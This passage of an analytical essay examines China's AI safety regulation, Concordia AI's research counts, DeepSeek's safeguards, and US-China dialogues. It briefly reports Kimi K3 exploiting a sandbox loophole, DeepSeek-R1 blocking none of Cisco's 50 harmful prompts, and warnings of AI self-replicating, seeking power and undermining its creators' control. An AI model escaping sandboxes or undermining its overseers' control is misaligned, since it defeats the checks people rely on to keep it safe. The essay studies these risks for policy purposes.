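| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test keeps a model from passing by refusing everything. Its questions must cover topics such as China's political system and history, so the model has to give an acceptable answer instead of changing the subject.

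The regulator defines an acceptable answer using the list of 31 risks. Eight concern forbidden content, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, including privacy. The remaining two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services. None concerns weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Elsewhere in the document, the regulator tells developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test for these risks.

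The filing rules therefore help Tse's case by proving that the state can stop a product before release and make its developer fix it, though they don't prove that China screens models for catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* builds on this kind of power, arguing that Beijing already has the legal tools to make companies adopt frontier safety policies. Adding questions about pathogens to the existing tests would be a small change, but catching a dangerous model inside a laboratory would require a larger one, because the rules exempt models that a company uses only for internal research or sells only to other businesses.

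Chinese regulators gave way to industry when drafting the rules, which also qualifies Tse's suggestion that China may be less open to capture by commercial lobbying. An early draft required almost perfectly truthful output, and the CAC relaxed this requirement after companies objected, correctly, that it was technically impossible.

### Removals and standards

Tse's figure of over 3,500 products removed from the market comes from a CAC enforcement campaign in spring 2025, whose targets included unregistered services and tools for faking people's faces and voices. This is real enforcement, and it protects people from fraud and humiliation. But it provides almost no evidence of how the CAC would treat a leading company whose best model had become dangerous, because the state gives up very little by removing a small face-swapping app.

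The surge in standards, with more in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, is equally hard to interpret without knowing what the standards cover. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for future technical standards included frontier risks. Since then, TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which first met in March 2026. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, its chair, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, used the meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, safety guardrails, data security and chatbots that imitate people.

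### The TC260 framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The best evidence that Chinese officials have catastrophic risks in mind appeared mostly after the op-ed. TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, each in September and under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote in version 1.0 (2024) that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In version 2.0 (2025), it added that such behaviour might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

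TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, with an English translation included. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the drafters came from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human prediction and control. This is close to the intelligence explosion in Tse's red lines.

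The main text divides risks into those inherent in AI systems, those that arise from their use, and wider effects on society, and matches them with technical and administrative countermeasures. The appendices include guidance on grading risks and managing AI agents. The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users make the final decisions.

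Chinese safety policy now addresses loss of control, but it is less clear what the framework requires anyone to do. The Carnegie Endowment observed that version 2.0 was not binding, although it might preview standards and perhaps regulations. The opening principles of version 3.0 give development and safety equal weight and then call innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), which is hard to reconcile with Tse's statement that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite.

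Testing also lags behind the text. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told state media that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, as well as tests for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported his remarks three days after the launch.

### Counting safety research

The op-ed's last item, that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, comes from Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The reports, with editions in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, cover domestic rules, diplomacy, technical research, company practice, and expert and public opinion. For the research chapter, Concordia AI counts technical papers relevant to the safety of frontier models and identifies the groups that write many of them.

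| Edition | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Nearly 15, averaged over six months | 11 |
| 2025 | More than double the previous year | About 31 |
| 2026 | 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 | 28 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *The State of AI Safety in China* and from Tse, and the 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The increase from 36 papers to 57 is 58%, usually rounded to 60%. It compares two single months, so conference deadlines may explain some of the increase, but growth from 15 papers to 57 in about two years is too large to attribute to deadlines alone.

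The number of groups is a less reliable measure. In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 groups that had written a substantial portion of the papers, whereas Tse described the 31 in the next edition as groups that had published "a few". The increase may partly reflect a looser definition, and the later fall to 28 does not necessarily mean that any group stopped work.

A count of frontier safety papers also can't separate research done for safety from research done for censorship. The 2024 edition highlighted work on making models unlearn knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Those tests have no obvious use to a censor, but unlearning does, because a method that removes a recipe for nerve gas from a model might also remove its knowledge of a massacre.

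It also cannot show whether developers apply the research. Twenty of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent researchers have "basically no money". Much of the growth has therefore taken place outside the companies that build China's leading models.

The argument has changed along with the figures. In 2024 it rested on better research and on diplomacy, as China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued a joint statement on AI with France and sought official talks. The op-ed a year later focused on regulators and the Politburo. By 2026, according to a summary in a Jewish World Review column, Concordia AI was reporting that official concern had shifted from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take. The reason for the shift is AI agents,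 which can do damage without producing any forbidden text.

### DeepSeek and the missing test results

Tse concedes that most Chinese developers publish no results on CBRN risk or loss of control. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

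The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Many releases are minor variants of other models, and the count would be more useful alongside an equivalent count for American companies. Chinese developers also test in private, as the filing rules require, but those tests mostly concern content, so they can't fill the gap Tse admits.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers at the American company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and it blocked none. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said it was the worst model his company had tested for giving out information useful for bioweapons. Amodei runs a competitor and favours export controls on China, but Cisco's result also suggested that the model's safeguards were weak.

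DeepSeek defended itself that September in a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in Nature. The paper also came up in Tse's conversation with Labenz. The company's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model ran behind DeepSeek's own risk-control system. That system does not protect copies that people download and run themselves.

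Tse can also point to Concordia AI's refusal tests of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's biological risk on the Monitoring Platform eventually fell even as its models improved, which suggests that the company had strengthened its safeguards. This is evidence that a Chinese developer can respond to criticism. But the improvement did not extend to openness. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found no documented safety testing before DeepSeek released the weights of its later model V3.2.

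By autumn 2026 DeepSeek was at least discussing the problem. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that describes AI agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". She also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment.

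### Whose safety?

Some critics accept that China regulates AI strictly but object to the purposes of that regulation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports scientific dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's political goals remain central and that parts of the Chinese idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that, as a result, leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat official positions. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from the group Human Rights in China cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI.

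The critics are clearly right about the filing rules, which require developers to test models for subversive content but not for help with making smallpox. This weakens several items in the op-ed, because pre-deployment assessment and product removals in China mainly serve political and consumer protection. But the critics' point doesn't apply to the TC260 framework, which includes a passage about AI replicating itself and seeking power, risks that have little to do with protecting the Party from dissent.

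Even officials who warn of real security risks may not mean the ones Tse has in mind. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. Someone with that view could conclude that China should build equally powerful models for its own defence.

For cooperation, the mix of concerns that China counts as "AI safety" matters more than its motive for addressing them. Two governments can share a test for self-replication while disagreeing about free speech, as long as their agreement names the test. An agreement to promote "AI safety" in general would be much riskier for democracies, since Beijing could cite it to justify its political controls.

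### Concern without a slowdown

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which complicates Tse's argument. The ranking carries some weight because CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of TC260's new working group. According to Concordia AI, CAICT has also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, which gives it a more immediate problem to work on. Tse's supporters can reply that the ranking predates version 3.0 of the framework, in which TC260 describes self-improvement as already under way.

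A harder test of this argument came in September 2026, when American AI leaders renewed their calls to slow frontier development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a Cold War tactic. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Xi later told Trump that AI must stay under human control, but that neither government agreed to any slowdown. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese developers needed to speed up until they could "also feel the risks".

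Even if Beijing took safety seriously, it had reason to distrust the proposal, because a pause would have preserved an American lead and the companies that held that lead had proposed it. The refusal still counts against a strong reading of Tse's title, because this was the clearest occasion so far on which taking safety seriously might have required China to give something up.

It does much less to support the argument that Tse set out to refute. That argument assumes China is so careless that American rules would be pointless, and the filing system alone makes this hard to believe. Thorbecke, who criticizes China's regulations as "burdensome", still concludes that Washington can no longer use the country as an excuse for doing nothing. Americans who want to race can still argue that China will not slow down, but a Chinese official could now make the same argument about the United States,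 because President Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

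## Forums and dialogues: Shanghai, the United Nations, Singapore and unofficial China–West talks

When each government can cite the other's racing as a reason not to slow down, it helps each to know what the other would do. Much of Tse's work is arranging meetings where Chinese and Western experts can ask one another about this. He is often the host or moderator, so what his guests say isn't evidence of his own views.

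### The Shanghai forums

The World AI Conference (WAIC) takes place in Shanghai every summer with Chinese government backing. On 5 July 2024 Concordia AI hosted a forum there on frontier AI safety. A senior Shanghai official opened it, and the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He.

According to Concordia AI (2024), the experts agreed most easily on the shortcomings of current methods. Dawn Song of Berkeley and three Chinese researchers concluded that current alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, could not make models safe. Tse moderated a panel on testing, whose members agreed that existing evaluations were ad hoc and inadequate. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that terms like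 "red-teaming" would mean the same thing everywhere. Wei Kai of CAICT argued that independent testers could lower the cost of safety for the whole industry.

There was less agreement about what to do. Zhang Ya-Qin wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety, while the law professor Ji Weidong supported one-third. Zhang Linghan, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, called China a "leading follower" whose rules also had to help the technology develop.

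The important difference for Tse's plan was over how countries should begin. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement", with experts in both countries comparing best practices first and their leaders perhaps agreeing on something later. Duncan Cass-Beggs of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which states accept broad principles and a process, then negotiate detailed protocols one at a time. Sheehan's approach is easier to start and suits precautions that are easy to adopt, such as a better test. It is much weaker where safety requires large sacrifices, so red lines would eventually need an agreement.

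In 2025 the conference held its first plenary on safety, where the head of CAICT warned of CBRN risk. The organisers issued an action plan that called for shared testing platforms, mutual recognition of results and exchanges of information about threats. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) was cautious about the plan, which came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's and did not specify a body to carry it out. Concordia AI's forum was one of 16 on safety and governance that year, compared with 15 the year before.

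In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote address himself. DigiChina's *Forum* places the speech amid tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models, which made the conference a chance for Beijing to offer its own approach to AI development. Concordia AI held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, where Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance.

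All three subjects were pressing. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before the conference opened. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE, puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may respond to the risks of such releases with tiered rules.

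Zheng Nanning discussed recursive self-improvement at the 2025 conference, saying that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rapid deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

The main result on global governance was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded at the 2026 conference. It aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. That is worthwhile, but an organisation built to spread access to AI is not an obvious place to negotiate limits on it.

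### The Geneva panel

Tse gave his views on 10 July 2025 in a half-hour panel, "From principles to practice: Governing advanced AI in action". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, hosted the panel during its AI for Good summit in Geneva. In the transcript from Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Tse lists four kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider damage to society.

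On misuse, he said that teams of AI agents could already exploit previously unknown flaws in real open-source software, and proposed giving defenders early access to new capabilities. He cited Beijing's ban on AI writing medical prescriptions automatically as an example of preventing accidents. He conceded that frontier systems still struggled to get past identity checks and to copy themselves in the real world, but argued for precaution even when a catastrophe has a low or unknown probability. As an example of damage to society, he gave AI's effects on the labour market, which he thought were too gradual and widespread for any one organisation to manage.

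When the moderator asked which measure the world should adopt, Tse said it was striking that there were more regulations on dumpling safety than on AI. He called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and offered two Chinese examples, registration before release and labels on AI-generated content. These are poorly matched to the gravest risks on his list, because labels do nothing about loss of control and the registration tests mostly concern content. Tse defended registration by saying it could adapt as people learned more about the threats.

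Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal objected to worrying about whether AI would "control Skynet three years from today" while it was already harming people. Signal had just needed to block Recall, a Microsoft feature that took regular screenshots of users' activity, including private messages. Tse's list is broad enough to include present harms. But Tiwari also complained that developers now disclose less about their models' faults than they did a few years ago, which is a problem for any plan that depends on companies sharing test results.

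### Singapore as a meeting place

Tse also took part in the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI, which produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for making general-purpose AI safe, including research on loss of control. He was one of more than 100 experts who contributed to the list.

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Singapore had an unusual combination of advantages. It has experience hosting such events, is neutral between the United States and China, and has its own AI safety institute and a busy model-testing industry. Many leading American and Chinese companies also have offices there. Concordia AI has opened an office in Singapore, so it has a stake in the city's success as a venue.

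The Consensus shows what a neutral host can achieve. Chinese and American scientists agreed on which problems to study, and governments can fund that research without trusting one another. But the document doesn't require anyone to withhold a model or admit an inspector, and a host would find it hardest to stay neutral on those subjects.

### The case for unofficial dialogue

Tse's precedent for unofficial talks is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War have met since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He says repeated meetings build trust and mutual understanding. Participants can then establish where they agree on the science and work out detailed policies to take home to their governments.

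Pugwash also provides an example of a usable proposal from scientists that failed for lack of political will. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests, and the idea reached both leaders. The two governments still couldn't agree on inspections, so their 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

Concordia AI has surveyed the Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Tse concluded from the survey that the dialogues had helped mainly in two ways, by revealing scientific agreement about frontier risks and by letting experts work on problems better suited to them than to diplomats, such as how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

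The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most prominent of these efforts. Leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have run them since 2023, and one meeting produced the five red lines that Tse took to Seoul. At the fourth, in Shanghai in July 2025, Tse signed a statement alongside Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying. It called on developers to give safety assurances and on countries to commit to verifiable red lines. Earlier statements had described the danger as mostly in the future, but this one warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

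### Two measures of success

Labenz, who had spent the summer reviewing AI safety charities, told Tse it was hard to judge whether work on US–China relations had any effect. Tse suggested judging a dialogue by whether it takes up important and urgent subjects that nobody was discussing, and whether it produces a consensus document, which he thinks can shift the range of ideas people consider politically possible.

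His example of the first was a recent international dialogue on crisis preparedness, where participants considered how AI could enable large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Policymakers were surprised that this could happen within a few years. The dialogue may have been the workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Concordia AI held alongside the 2025 conference with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes.

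Surprise is evidence that people learned something, but not that they changed a budget or wrote a plan when they got home. A consensus document is weak evidence of what the officials who stayed away think, because most people who attend a dialogue on catastrophic risk already worry about it.

The dialogues' influence is easier to see in laboratories' policies than in governments'. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab adopted the language of red lines from the scientists' meetings in the risk framework they wrote together. By contrast, Concordia AI's summary of the 2025 action plan, which appeared days after the Shanghai statement, mentions testing and emergency response but no red lines. Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo, during the same visit, but the official accounts don't disclose which risks they discussed. Confidentiality also makes influence harder to trace.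 The crisis workshop, for example, met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

A stricter test would be whether governments later adopted a specific procedure proposed in a dialogue. The closest candidate is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Participants in the workshop had discussed similar topics a year earlier, but many other people had also proposed hotlines, and there is no evidence that the workshop brought about the agreement.

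China's welcome for foreign scientists doesn't necessarily extend to people who might write sanctions. Tse said he felt "pretty mainstream" in China, where conference organisers went to great trouble to attract foreign guests. But Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. At the time, Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

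Concordia AI can still get meetings in both China and the United States. In October 2026 its staff briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters, after events around the UN General Assembly and meetings in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng said that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia AI can describe Chinese opinion to them, but it can't commit the Chinese government to slowing down.

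### Trust and open models

Labenz raised the main objection with Tse. Many American officials believe that nobody can trust the Chinese Communist Party. They say that however China regulates chatbots at home, the United States must assume China will pursue military AI or a breakthrough to superintelligence, and must therefore do the same.

Tse replied that the fear of secret development was "not grounded in the reality" of Chinese AI. He said that China's best models were openly available, so outsiders could audit them, and that private companies had built them, not the government. He added that the few hundred leading researchers in the field belonged to one international community and most knew each other.

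Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, supports the first part of this reply. But openness is a policy that companies can change. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* attributes this openness largely to self-interest, because releasing weights brings a Chinese start-up attention, investors and talent. After the 2026 conference, He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, expected China to stay with open models "for now".

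Safer release practices also weaken Tse's argument from openness. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 temporarily withholds a model's weights from the public, and Concordia AI's rule against releasing red-zone models would withhold those models' weights permanently. Foreign governments therefore couldn't download the most dangerous models, which they would most want to inspect. Independent foreign testers would need access before release, which publishing the weights doesn't give them.

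Export controls that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026 could make it harder for foreigners to examine Chinese models. They cover 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API. Foreign API users can send requests to a model on the company's servers but can't examine its weights.

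The draft doesn't end open release. Six days later an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter also said the controls were not the end of open weights. But they do give the state more say over which models foreigners may examine, which makes it harder to treat openness as private firms' free choice.

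The draft would ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Any government would protect such systems, but they are also the ones American officials mean when they talk about secret development. Releasing more open commercial models cannot reassure those officials about these systems.

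Openness has not won much trust in Washington so far. American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese models because they are cheap and good. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of these models, and that two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation.

Tse's reply therefore shows that not everything in Chinese AI is hidden, but something important still might be. A stronger answer is that much cooperation doesn't require trust. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues to Americans that they have a security interest in working with China on AI safety even if they don't trust it, share frontier models with it or slow down. Warning a rival about a runaway agent is worthwhile if the agent could come back across the border. But an agreement to stop training a model would still need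 trust or verification.

### Chip controls

Tse considers American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China perhaps the most significant obstacle to cooperation from the Chinese perspective. The Chinese industry sees them as an attempt to hold back the country's progress and preserve American supremacy. He added that much computing power goes to civilian uses such as medical diagnosis, so the controls could make ordinary people's lives worse. The resulting resentment makes it harder to work on shared dangers.

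There is good evidence for the resentment. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing at first gave proposals for AI talks the "cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. But China later agreed to talk while the controls were still in place, so they evidently delayed dialogue more than they prevented it.

The case for the controls is that computing power determines who can build the most capable models. According to Fudan University, Anthropic said in a May 2026 report that advanced chips are essential for training frontier models. The company warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the American lead to a few months through loopholes, overseas data centres and distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic competes with those laboratories, but its motives don't affect whether training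 frontier models requires advanced chips.

McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only maximum pressure through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, can change its calculations. A large lead could also give American companies time to be careful without falling behind. That would help only if they used the time for safety, and Trump has said he intends to outpace China.

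Tse doubts that the controls will hold China back for long. He pointed to Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by linking many more of them together, and to China's power grid, which in a decade has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. Labenz answered that credible Western analysts expected the American-led supply chain to make more than ten times as many chips as China for about five years. Washington has something valuable to bargain with if the analysts are right, but the controls damage goodwill for little benefit if Tse is right about Huawei.

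Relaxing the controls might even reduce the openness that Tse values. Tech Policy Press observes that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to both serve many users and train their next models, so letting other people run the models is attractive. With plenty of chips, some start-ups might prefer to keep their weights private and sell access.

### The official talks

Chip export controls were already complicating talks on AI safety when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The meeting made little progress. At Concordia AI's forum that July, Xue Lan and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, both acknowledged that the two sides might have expected different things from it.

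Tse criticised the two-year gap that followed, though senior leaders showed some signs of interest. In autumn 2025 Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. After the presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume the dialogue, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of Trump's visit to Beijing, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported.

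Some American supporters of the talks had different reasons from Tse's. Former officials told Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is useful for persuading sceptics in Congress, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less in the talks.

The new dialogue met in September, and on the 20th, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two sides to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that they kept chip controls out of the discussion, which avoided the problem that had spoiled the Geneva talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that the timing was awkward, because Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails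 while his officials negotiated some.

Lee reports that during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The channel is the nearest thing yet to the emergency response that Tse has wanted since 2024. For the channel to be useful in a crisis, the governments need to agree on what counts as an incident and how much each must reveal, since a government may be reluctant to report an accident in a secret project.

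Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three weeks after the summit, Beijing proposed its export controls. In November the United States and nine allies signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China.
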